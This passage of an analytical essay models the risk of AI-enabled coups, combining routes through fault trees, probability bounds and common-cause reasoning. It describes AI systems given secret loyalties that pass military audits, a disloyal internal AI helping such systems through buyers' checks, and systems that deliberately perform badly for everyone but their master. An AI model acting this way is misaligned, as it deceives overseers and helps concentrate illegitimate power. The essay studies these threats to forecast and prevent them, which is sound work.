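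The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. It was arguing that the technique in the report had not exposed any of Mythos's special abilities, not that rivals had matched Mythos. It still described Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though it had an interest in both claims.

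The episode also gave the government more say over who may use such models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A new executive order invited companies to offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Government involvement of this kind makes it harder for a chief executive to be the only person with a powerful model, but somewhat easier for a head of state, who would otherwise have no special claim on what the companies build.

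#### How far ahead the leader is

If one company had a large and lasting lead, its executives would be much closer to exclusive access. The public rankings of late 2026 do not show such a lead. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57, while Google's best entry had 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next at 60, ten points above Google's best score in October.

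Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, had shown a similar pattern before the November releases. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's best model 166 and Anthropic's 164. Which company led depended on the subject as well as the month, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering.

Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of scientific knowledge. The same three companies held the top places at the end of 2026, so the frontier had neither spread much more widely nor shrunk to one project. Models that anyone can download were further behind. Artificial Analysis found in October that their gap to the leader had grown from 3 points to 12, but some of that growth may be because it changed several of the tests in its index at the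 same time.

All these rankings compare only the models that companies let others test, which limits their value as evidence about exclusive access. Three companies with similar public models could have quite different private ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where some employees have privileged access, and that companies may come to keep some systems for internal use only. The paper acknowledges that much is unknown about what companies use internally.

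The length of a lead also matters less than the speed of progress during it. If AI research became ten times faster, a company six months ahead would have a lead worth five years of progress at the old rate. The close race of 2026 is therefore good evidence that no company had exclusive access through its public models then, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI does most of the research.

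### Automated militaries

In 2026 the United States began reorganising its armed forces around unmanned systems. In June President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put a single manager in charge of unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described as a way to bring the military's drone operations together. It would be the twelfth US combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

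The command was not yet operational at the start of December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November in which the officials responsible said they wanted to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials wrote that without legislation the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

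Despite the new command's name, these plans do not amount to an automated military. Its mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground. The timetable also includes career fields for robotics in the armed services, which suggests that people will go on working with the machines. The plans would bring drone forces now scattered across the services under one four-star headquarters. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and a unified command makes that harder to guarantee as its systems need fewer operators. While the systems still need many operators, the commander depends on subordinates to obey, much like any other senior officer.

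People disagree about what "autonomy" covers, which is partly why it is difficult to say how much of it Pentagon policy permits. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the official definitions need an update and that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A count of such weapons, or a forecast of when an army will have many of them, would depend on the definition used. Counting the people a force needs avoids some of this problem.

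According to Davidson and colleagues, military AI systems in April 2025 were designed only to follow instructions, and human operators had to make sure that their use was lawful. If the operators disappear and the design stays the same, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order. To prevent this, the systems would sometimes have to reject an order that a commander insists is legal. Davidson and colleagues expect many people to be reluctant to trust a machine with that decision. Keeping AI strictly obedient could therefore reduce the risk of accidents today but increase the risk of a coup later.

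These developments concern the United States. A forecast for China or Russia needs separate evidence about how many soldiers machines have replaced there. A ruler who faces fewer checks on military policy may be able to replace soldiers with machines faster.

### What had happened by December 2026

Parts of two conditions, exclusive access and automated militaries, were publicly visible. Companies had withheld powerful capabilities from the public, and a government had cut off access to two leading models in a single evening. But the group with access was never small enough, or far enough ahead of others, for its access to count as exclusive. The United States was building institutions for unmanned warfare, though an automated military was still a projection.

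Secret loyalty existed in narrow forms in test models, and backdoors had appeared in the real world. A model that could scheme for a hidden master across many situations was still conjecture, though audits were weak enough that a real case might go unnoticed for some time. The case for singular loyalty rested mainly on arguments about what leaders would want and could demand. Obedient AI tools were common, but it was also conjecture that an AI workforce could replace the staff of a major institution and put its leader above the law.

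A forecaster can track the size of a lead, or the number of people needed to operate a drone force, from year to year and extrapolate. No comparable yearly data exist for secret loyalties, so forecasters have to estimate their probability by judging motives, oversight and detection, and the range of reasonable estimates is much wider.

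## The routes to a coup, each written as its own chain

None of the conditions above is enough for a coup on its own. A forecaster therefore has to combine them into routes, which are sets of conditions that together would be enough, and then estimate each route as a chain.

Davidson and colleagues describe four routes that use military AI. They also describe conventional coups and democratic backsliding, which AI could make easier even if the armed forces stayed human.

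### Four routes that use military AI

The simplest route starts with a flawed command structure. Autonomous systems replace enough soldiers, the systems put one person's orders above the law, that person orders them to take power, and nobody manages to stop them. Training them to consider the law might not help much, because a leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade the systems to support the coup.

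With secret loyalties, the plotter can be outside the chain of command. Someone gives an AI system a hidden loyalty, the system or its successors pass the military's tests, the armed forces deploy them widely, and the plotter gives the order. Testing at the point of purchase may come too late, because if a company's internal AI is already disloyal, it can work hard to get the military systems through the buyer's checks.

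Hacking could work even if the military systems have neither kind of loyalty. This route requires that the armed forces deploy the systems, that the plotter has much stronger cyber capabilities than the defenders, and that an attack disables some systems and takes control of others. Davidson and colleagues argue that breaking into enough systems at once could be more plausible than it may seem, because one AI project might design most of a country's military systems and reuse software across them. A few flaws could then expose the majority.

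In a secret build-up, the plotter creates a new force instead of taking over the existing one. Today this would take many workers and a lot of time, and someone would notice. AI that could handle both design and manufacturing would need no workers and much less time. In one scenario, a company owns many factories and versatile robots. When the government plans to break up the company's monopoly, its chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones and uses the drones to take power. Of the four military routes, only this one works in a country whose armed forces have not already deployed autonomous systems.

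### Conventional coups and backsliding

In another of their stories, the armed forces are still mostly human, but nearly everyone in them relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and have it tell all personnel that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This old tactic of making success look inevitable works here without any robots.

A head of state could use AI to carry out an executive coup in two ways. With exclusive access to AI that excels at political strategy, they could win large majorities, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively. Or they could replace officials with loyal AI systems, including those in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

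Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to raise the background risk of coups. Job losses could cause unrest, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do. If officers used ordinary troops to seize power during unrest over AI-driven unemployment, AI would have helped provoke the coup, but the coup would belong in the estimate only if AI also made the seizure itself possible or much easier.

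In the table, "yes" means that the route cannot work without the condition.

| Route | Military AI already deployed | AI loyal to the plotter | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Yes | Yes, openly | No |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Yes | Yes, secretly | No, but it makes detection less likely |
| Hacking of military AI | Yes | Not in the military systems | Yes, to cyber capabilities |
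| Secret build-up of force | No | Yes, in the plotter's own force | Yes, to weapons development |
| Conventional military coup | No | Either this or exclusive access | Either this or loyal AI |
| Executive coup | No | Usually this or exclusive access | Usually this or loyal AI |

No condition has a "yes" in every row. The secret build-up needs loyalty because robots that refuse illegal orders are no use to someone raising a private army. The last row has "usually" because cheap AI labour could help a leader watch and prosecute opponents even if the AI obeyed the law and everyone else had equally good systems.

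Every route also needs the later steps of the chain set out earlier: someone tries to seize power, the attempt works well enough, and resistance fails.

### Ingredients and routes

Secret loyalties, exclusive access and automated militaries are ingredients of a coup, and none of them is a complete route to one. People sometimes summarise the danger by saying that a coup could come from any of the three, which only looks like a disjunctive model.

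Suppose the chance that each condition exists in some country by a given date is 20% for secret loyalties, 30% for exclusive access and 40% for an automated military, and that the three are independent. The chance that at least one exists is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6), or about 66%. That figure is very weak evidence of how likely a coup is, because each condition is only one ingredient.

The secret loyalty route starts from the same 40% chance of an automated military. If there is a 10% chance that the loyalty is in enough of the military's systems, a 30% chance that the plotter then gives the order, and a 50% chance that the coup succeeds, the probability of a coup by this route is 0.6%. The other routes would add to this, but the probability of each has to be calculated by multiplying its own steps.

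The sound form is therefore "this full set, or that full set". Logicians call it disjunctive normal form: several groups of conditions, with "and" inside each group and "or" between the groups. For the first two rows of the table, it reads:

(automated military AND open loyalty AND attempt AND success) OR (automated military AND secret loyalty AND attempt AND success)

It is a mistake to assign probabilities to risk factors and combine them as though each were sufficient for a coup. Davidson and colleagues avoid this by discussing risk factors and routes in separate chapters. A list of risk factors is still useful for prevention, since removing one can close several routes.

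A similar confusion affects assessments of other AI risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that most public estimates measure what a model can do, which is a source of risk and not the risk itself. For example, a risk model that uses a score from a test of hacking skill must also account for who would use the skill, against what, and with what result. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes between a hazard, the event it may lead to, and the consequences of that event. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In these terms, a secret loyalty is a hazard, and a coup is the event it may lead to.

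### Fault trees

The fault tree is engineers' standard notation for an outcome that several combinations of causes can produce. Bell Laboratories introduced it in 1962 and Boeing developed it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse malfunctions. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, known as the top event, at the top and works down through its causes. Any one of the causes under an OR gate is enough, while those under an AND gate must all occur, as when a machine has two pumps and stops only if both break.

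*Fault Tree Analysis*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, also describes "undeveloped events", whose causes the analyst has not broken down because they are outside the study's scope or because there are no data. "Someone decides to attempt a coup" is an obvious candidate.

The minimal cut set is the most useful concept for coup risk. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as a set of basic events that causes the top event, which here is a coup. A cut set is minimal if no smaller set within it would cause that event. A route is a cut set, and a well-written route is a minimal one. Exclusive access is not a cut set because it would not cause a coup on its own. A secret build-up in a country that also has an automated army is a cut set but not a minimal one, because the coup would have succeeded without the army's robots.

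A standard fault tree assumes that a cut set still breaks the system however many other failures occur. This assumption suits machines better than politics, because a second plotter with equally strong AI might stop the first. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had access to the most powerful capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check. A forecaster using a fault tree therefore has to include in each route the condition that no rival prevents the coup.

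*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) is an early application of fault trees to AI. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by AI that far surpasses humans in every respect and takes control from them. Near the top of the tree, an AND gate joins six conditions, including that someone builds an AI able to improve itself and that attempts to contain it fail. The tree has alternatives lower down. For instance, the self-improving AI might have a new design or be a digital copy of a human brain. The same model is therefore a chain at one level and a set of routes at another. This is also true of the coup routes, which share their last steps but differ in how the plotter gains control.

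Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, but they did record doubt about the structure itself. Where they could not tell whether one safety measure failing would be enough or whether several had to fail, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each reading a probability. The same doubt arises with coups. Suppose a country audits its military AI for secret loyalties and also buys from several suppliers, and each measure has an independent 20% chance of failing. If either measure alone is enough for safety, the country is unprotected only when both fail, which has a 4% chance. If safety needs both measures, the chance of failure is 36%. A forecaster who thinks the two readings equally likely should use the average, 20%.

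The notation cannot make up for bad inputs. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes an early Apollo estimate of the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely. The estimate was so low that it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

Specialists also do not agree that a fault tree is the right structure for risks from AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts and report no consensus on which structure suits which kind of risk. They add that even comparing results is difficult when two groups model the same scenario with different structures. Their work covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and, to some extent, loss of control to AI, all of which are at least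 as well studied as AI-enabled coups.

### Is the list complete?

Davidson and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. For example, it omits the case where a country automates its police but not its army, and a plotter who controls the police could arrest the government. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem for people choosing careers, mentions that someone with a very large lead in AI might use superhuman persuasion to get others to hand over power. Its author, Rose Hadshar, also co-wrote the Forethought report.

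Sotala (2018) raised a similar worry about AI takeover in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He complained that most discussion assumed one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The chapter he summarises sets out alternatives at each stage, including other ways an AI could become dangerous and other points at which it might turn against people.

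A forecaster who leaves out some routes will tend to underestimate the risk. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds for this reason. But an estimate is a lower bound only if the figures for the included routes are sound, because an exaggerated figure for one route can outweigh the omission of another.

Barrett and Baum dealt with omissions by adding a branch labelled "other" at many points in their tree. This makes the list formally complete, but someone still has to estimate the probability of each "other" branch. If the named routes come to 6% and a forecaster believes a quarter of the total risk lies outside them, the total is 8%. The quarter is a guess, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

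### Overlap, and Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues wrote the earlier story about Dr Reeves, who runs the government programme Project Prometheus, to show their three risk factors working together. Reeves has an obedient AI staff and an AI adviser that only he can use. The adviser suggests the secret loyalties, and Reeves's project is so far ahead technically that no outside tester can find them.

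A forecaster who treats each risk factor as a route will count this coup three times, but Reeves takes only one route, through secret loyalties in military AI. The loyalty got into the systems because the staff were obedient, and nobody found it because of the technical lead. His adviser is not strictly necessary either, since Reeves could have had the idea himself. Without such details, the minimal cut set is that the military relies on the systems, the systems are secretly loyal to Reeves, he gives the order, and nobody can countermand it.

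The risk factors also strengthen one another. Exclusive access makes it easier to create a secret loyalty, which can in turn make access more exclusive, because the system can help its master fully while deliberately performing badly for everyone else. These links affect whether a forecaster can treat the routes as independent.

The routes themselves can also overlap. The officers who hack the military's AI adviser are using hacking to carry out a conventional coup. A president who has removed the courts' power through backsliding will find it easier to insist on robots that obey only the president. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, made the same point about four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans. They are not mutually exclusive, and an AI could follow one and then another. Because routes can overlap, simply adding their probabilities will overstate the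 risk, though the list of routes is still valid.

### One route or two?

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours groups the routes differently from the Forethought report. It lists flawed command, secret loyalties and hacking together as ways to carry out an automated military coup, and puts the secret build-up under "overwhelming cognitive advantage", along with superhuman persuasion. One forecaster might therefore count four military routes and another three, or just one, even if they agree about what could happen.

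Dividing a route is harmless if its probability is divided too. Suppose a forecaster gives hacking a 4% chance of leading to a coup, then splits it into hacking by a head of state and hacking by a company executive. If the two are mutually exclusive, their probabilities should add up to 4%, for example 3% and 1%. But a forecaster who considers each on its own might well give them 3% each, raising the total to 6% even though only the wording has changed.

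Finer division can quickly produce too many categories to manage. Barrett and Baum's diagram of failed attempts to give AI safe goals combines three kinds of attempt, five ways of failing and two periods when failure could happen, and so ends in 30 boxes. Jackson and colleagues report scepticism about such detail where data are sparse, because it can give a false sense of accuracy.

One way to make the division less arbitrary is to ask what would block each route. Davidson and colleagues propose a different rule for each of the four military routes:

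- Flawed command structure: distribute control of military AI among several officials.
- Secret loyalties: develop military AI with systems from more than one provider.
- Hacking: use AI to strengthen the defences of critical systems before deployment.
- Secret build-up: put weapons development under substantial government oversight.

Two routes are worth separating if a measure could block one but not the other. By this test, hacking by a president and hacking by an executive are mostly one route, since better defences would obstruct both. Secret loyalties might count as two routes, because defences that stop a foreign spy may not stop the company's own chief executive. The test still requires judgment, but it bases the number of routes on differences that matter for policy.

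### Gradual concentration of power

Hadshar is also concerned about extreme power concentration, a process that need not include a coup. In the 80,000 Hours profile, the term means that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar expects it to come from some combination of power grabs, economic forces that make a few people enormously rich, and interference with everyone else's ability to understand what is happening.

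In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described to Zershaaneh Qureshi how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems that favour the companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and many are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

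This outcome differs from a coup because nobody in the story seizes the state, and either can happen without the other. As the 80,000 Hours profile points out, no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so even a group that seized one government could be far from controlling all of those decisions. A coup in a small country might have no effect on who makes decisions elsewhere.

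Another of Hadshar's stories is harder to classify. The US government puts all AI development under a council, whose AI systems come from a company called Apex AI and subtly promote Apex's interests. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second company are powerful enough to take over the council, but they don't need to, because its major decisions already go their way. The hidden bias is a secret loyalty, so one could argue that the executives have taken state power illegitimately without anyone noticing. Forecasters who count such cases as coups should say so, because their estimates will not be comparable with those that count only open seizures or the removal of the last effective check on a ruler.

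If the gradual process ends with a president dissolving the legislature, it is an executive coup, which is already on the list, so adding it as a new route would count it twice. If it never reaches that point, it needs a separate estimate, but it can still affect the coup estimate as a risk factor. People whose work has no economic value cannot put much pressure on a government by striking, so resistance is more likely to fail whichever route a plotter takes.

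## Whether the routes are independent

A single change, such as mass unemployment, can make every route easier at once. The total risk therefore depends on how strongly the routes are correlated, as well as on the probability of each. A forecaster who knows only the separate probabilities can't calculate the total, but can calculate its upper and lower bounds.

### The lowest and highest possible totals

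These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly in 1935 from rules implicit in George Boole's work.

The chance that at least one route succeeds lies between the chance of the likeliest route and the sum of the separate chances. For routes A, B and C:

max(P(A), P(B), P(C)) ≤ P(A or B or C) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B) + P(C))

The chance that all of several conditions hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. To find the lower limit, count the failures. If three conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, each fails 10% of the time. Even if no two ever fail together, the failures take up only 30% of cases, so all three hold in at least 70%. In symbols:

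max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ min(P(A), P(B), P(C))

With a different number of conditions, the 2 becomes that number minus one.

If a country faces three routes to a coup, each with a 10% chance of success, it stays safe only if all three fail. By the second formula, the chance that all three fail is between 70% and 90%, so the risk of a coup is between 10% and 30%, which matches the first formula.

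| How the three routes go together | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.9³ | 27.1% |
| They are mutually exclusive | 10% + 10% + 10% | 30% |

The figure for independent routes is close to the top of the range, and it gets closer as the probabilities get smaller. Three independent routes at 1% each give 2.97%, and the maximum is 3%. So if the separate probabilities are right, a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence may greatly overestimate the total but can underestimate it only slightly.

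Dependence between routes matters less when one route is much more likely than the others. If three routes have probabilities of 20%, 5% and 2%, the total probability must be between 20% and 27%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 20% estimate.

### Conditions that several routes share

Three of the four routes that use military AI work only if the armed forces have already deployed it. If that deployment has a 40% chance of happening, and each of the three routes then has a 25% chance of success, each route has a 10% chance overall. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds after deployment is 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%. Multiplying by the 40% chance of deployment gives a 23.1% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 27.1% if the routes were fully independent.

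If deployment has a 20% chance, and each of the three routes has a 50% chance once deployment happens, each route again has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one route succeeds is now 20% × (1 − 0.5³), which is 17.5%.

To see why the total falls, imagine 1,000 countries in this position. Each route would work in 100 of them, which makes 300 working routes, but a country needs only one for a coup to happen. If the routes are independent, the 300 are spread over 271 countries. With the 40% condition they are in 231 countries, and with the 20% condition they are in 175, because more countries have two or three working routes.

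The shared condition means that the three separate figures of 10% partly count the same danger, not that anyone is safer. The estimate should also change sharply once we know whether the condition holds. In the 20% case, the risk from these routes rises from 17.5% to 87.5% if the armed forces deploy the systems, and falls to zero if they never do.

The simplest way to handle a shared condition is to write it once, before the routes split: automated military AND (open loyalty OR secret loyalty OR hacking), with the remaining steps of each route inside the brackets. The secret build-up of force stays outside this expression because it doesn't need the state's systems. If it has an independent 10% chance, combining it with the 23.1% for the other three routes gives 30.8%, while four independent routes at 10% each would give 34.4%.

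Another shared condition, besides deployment, is a single AI project far ahead of the rest, which Davidson and colleagues worry about. Such a project could leave most military systems with the same flaws for a hacker to find, and it could be the only organisation with enough expertise to check those systems for secret loyalties. Its lead could also give its leaders the exclusive access that a secret build-up requires.

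A war, or the threat of one, could have a similar effect by pushing the armed forces to deploy AI before anyone had settled the command structure, tested thoroughly for hidden loyalties or removed common flaws. Because the routes share these conditions too, even 23.1% is probably too high for three routes at 10% each.

### How engineers treat common causes

Engineers have dealt with this problem, which they call common-cause failure, for decades. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* defines it as the failure of two or more similar components, within the time they are needed, from a similar cause. In its example, two valves on redundant lines are more likely to both fail than their independent failure rates would suggest if they have a similar design and manufacturer and get equally heavy use in the same environment.

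The simplest calculation uses the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure probability into the chance that it fails from its own cause and the chance that a shared cause disables the whole group. If two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing, and 10% of those failures come from a cause that stops both, then the shared cause stops both pumps 0.1% of the time. Two individual failures coincide about 0.008% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). The total is about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% (1% × 1%) expected if the pumps failed independently.

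*Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts, uses a more detailed version that gives separate probabilities to two components failing together, three failing together, and so on. It lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors that can link failures. Buying different equipment removes only some of these links. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, even though the two types were there partly to back each other up.

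A coup needs only one route to succeed, so a common cause lowers the chance of at least one success, provided the routes' separate probabilities stay the same. With the engineers' redundant pumps, a common cause raises the risk instead, because trouble comes only if both pumps fail. A common cause also raises the risk when it affects safeguards that back each other up, or when it is a hidden cause that makes several premises in a chain true together.

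The engineers also found that dependence can be exaggerated. Some NRC models put the same component in several overlapping groups, which can count a common cause twice. In other cases, analysts applied figures for similar components within one reactor unit to components in different units. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different units, so NRC concluded that these models overestimated the risk.

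Nobody has a comparable record of AI-enabled coups, so forecasters can't measure how strongly the routes are linked. They can still name each shared cause and estimate its probability, instead of choosing one general figure for "correlation". Nuclear engineers have also been moving in this direction. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a technique that explicitly includes the causes of failure in the calculation.

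### Whether interacting risk factors raise the risk

Davidson and colleagues argue that the links between their three risk factors, such as those in the Reeves story, make coups more likely than they would be if the factors were independent. Exclusive access could also help with open loyalty, since a head of state could ask AI advisers how to get loyal systems into the army and whether the systems already there would support a coup. Secretly loyal systems could mislead their master's opponents with bad advice.

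These links are plausible, but whether they raise the risk of a coup depends on what the coup requires. In a hypothetical case, exclusive access has a 30% chance. Secret loyalty has a 5% chance if nobody has exclusive access and a 40% chance if somebody does. Without a link, the chance of secret loyalty would be 5% in both cases.

| | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | 5% | 15.5% |
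| Both factors | 1.5% | 12% |
| Exactly one factor | 32% | 21.5% |
| At least one factor | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The link makes it eight times as likely that both factors exist but doesn't change the chance that at least one does. All the additional secret loyalties appear in cases where somebody already has exclusive access, and the 33.5% already included those cases.

If a coup needs both factors, the link therefore multiplies the risk by eight. The link also raises the risk if one factor is enough but having both makes success more likely. For example, if the chance of a coup is 2% with exactly one factor and 20% with both, the link raises the risk from about 0.9% to 2.8%. But if the chance is 10% whether a plotter has one factor or both, the risk is 3.35% with or without the link, and the claim fails.

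"Higher than if they were independent" could also mean higher than if secret loyalty had the same overall chance, 15.5%, but were unrelated to exclusive access. The chance of both factors would then be about 4.7%, and the chance of at least one would be about 40.9%. Compared with those figures, the link still raises the chance of both, but it lowers the chance of at least one. A forecaster has to decide whether to estimate what the link adds or to combine two overall probabilities that already include it.

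The claim holds for most of the routes Davidson and colleagues describe, because those routes combine several ingredients. It does not support treating each risk factor as a complete route and then raising the total because the factors interact.

### One plotter with several options

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that methods designed for machines can go badly wrong when applied to plotters, because plotters compare their options, whereas a pump doesn't choose to fail. In its example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans: plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance.

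An attacker who knows nothing more will choose B and succeed 60% of the time. An attacker who can find out in advance whether each plan would work will succeed whenever at least one would. If the plans are independent, the chance of that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.4), or 72%, the same as if the attacker could try both.

Investigating B alone is enough to raise the attacker's chance of success to 72%. The attacker uses B in the 60% of cases where it would work and tries A in the other 40%, which adds 40% × 30%, or 12 percentage points. Less informative research may have no effect. If it can only move the estimate for B to 80% or 40%, and the estimate for A to 35% or 25%, B is always the better choice and the attacker still succeeds 60% of the time.

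The same reasoning applies to a single plotter who has three possible routes to a coup, each with a 10% chance of working. If the plotter has to choose without knowing which would work, and a failed attempt ends in prison, the risk is 10%. If the plotter can tell which routes would work, the risk is 27.1%. The routes are therefore substitutes, and adding more raises the risk only if the plotter can investigate them or try again.

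AI could provide that information. The head of state who asks an adviser whether the army's systems are loyal enough is doing what Brown and Cox call research. Exclusive access to good strategic advice could therefore raise the risk by helping the plotter choose the right route, even if it made no route easier.

An attacker's patience has a similar effect. Brown and Cox point out that an attacker may wait until the chance of success reaches some threshold, so the success rate of attempts depends on that threshold. A president with years left in office can wait to see which route opens, while an executive whose company is about to lose its lead may have to use whichever route is available.

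A forecast can also change the choice it is meant to predict. In another of their examples, the defender ranks the likely attacks reasonably, but the attacker reads the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and picks the one in the middle.

In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a committee of the US National Academies made a related criticism of the department's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The committee said the department had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm an attack would do. It recommended exploring models in which attackers choose whatever best serves their aims. It also noted that terrorists can't afford to develop attacks with every major pathogen. Similarly, few plotters could pursue every route to a coup, but a forecaster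 who combines the routes as if each were a separate attempt implicitly assumes that they do.

However, plotters who compare all the options may be unusual. Davidson and colleagues think that many people would seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity. Someone like this doesn't switch to the next best route when the first one closes, and may never make an attempt. The risk from opportunists therefore depends mainly on how many people are in a position to have such an opportunity.

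### Several possible plotters

A head of state, the chief executive of an AI company and a group of officers each decide separately whether to attempt a coup. If one decides against it, another may still try, so each adds to the total risk. If three actors each have a 10% chance of carrying out a successful coup, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27.1%, provided the three chances are independent and the actors don't interfere with each other.

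There is some historical support for treating different plotters as partly separate. In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counted 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008, of which 55 were caused by military coups and 27 by takeovers by elected leaders. Both were more likely in poor or stagnating economies, but their other causes differed. Military coups were most likely in former military dictatorships, while takeovers by leaders tended to happen in new democracies with presidential constitutions or rich natural resources.

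Svolik found that the yearly risk of a democracy breaking down through a military coup fell from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades of democracy, but found no such fall for takeovers by leaders. Davidson and colleagues attribute the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced those soldiers, an old democracy could again become more vulnerable to military coups while still facing the risk of takeover by its leader.

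One plotter can also stop another. Mohamed Morsi won Egypt's presidency in 2012, gave himself broad powers by decree and replaced key generals and judges. In July 2013 the army removed him, amid mass protests and suspicions that he was preparing a takeover. Svolik points out that nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed another competitive election. If the army did prevent an executive coup, it did so by carrying out a military one, so the total number of coups was no lower.

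Even when only one of two plotters can succeed, adding the chances each would have alone overstates the total risk. Suppose each would have an independent 10% chance of success if the other did not exist. In 1% of cases both would have succeeded alone, but only the faster one does. If each is equally likely to be faster, each actually succeeds 9.5% of the time, and the total is 19%, the same as for two independent routes. Adding 10% and 10% gives 20% because it counts the 1% twice.

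Rivals can also stop one another without taking power themselves. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on many countries and sixteen case studies to examine rulers who set up other security forces to balance the army. Coup attempts against these rulers were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. But attempts were no less frequent, and creating a new force raised the odds of one in the following year.

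Rival plotters would have to block each other heavily to cancel the risk that additional plotters add. If there is one plotter, with no rivals and a 10% chance of success, the risk is 10%. If there are three, and each would have a 10% chance without opposition, their rivalry has to cut each chance to about 3.5% to bring the total back to 10%. If it only halves each chance to 5%, the total is 14.3%.

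Davidson and colleagues believe that a single leading AI project would be significantly more dangerous than several, which implies that they expect blocking to matter more than the additional plotters. De Bruin's results support part of this view, since they show that rivals make a coup less likely to succeed. They are weaker evidence about automated forces, because the protection came from soldiers who decided to resist. Two forces that bought their AI from the same company might both obey its chief executive, and neither would then check the other.

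### Which dependencies raise the total

| Dependency | Effect on the chance of at least one coup |
|---|---|
| Several routes need the same condition | Lowers it, if each route's own probability stays the same |
| Two routes can't both succeed | Raises it slightly, if each route's own probability already allows for the other |
| One risk factor makes another likelier | Raises it if a coup needs both, or if having both helps; otherwise no effect |
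| One plotter has to choose a single route | Lowers it, except if the plotter knows which routes would work |
| More people are in a position to plot | Raises it |
| Rivals block one another | Lowers it |
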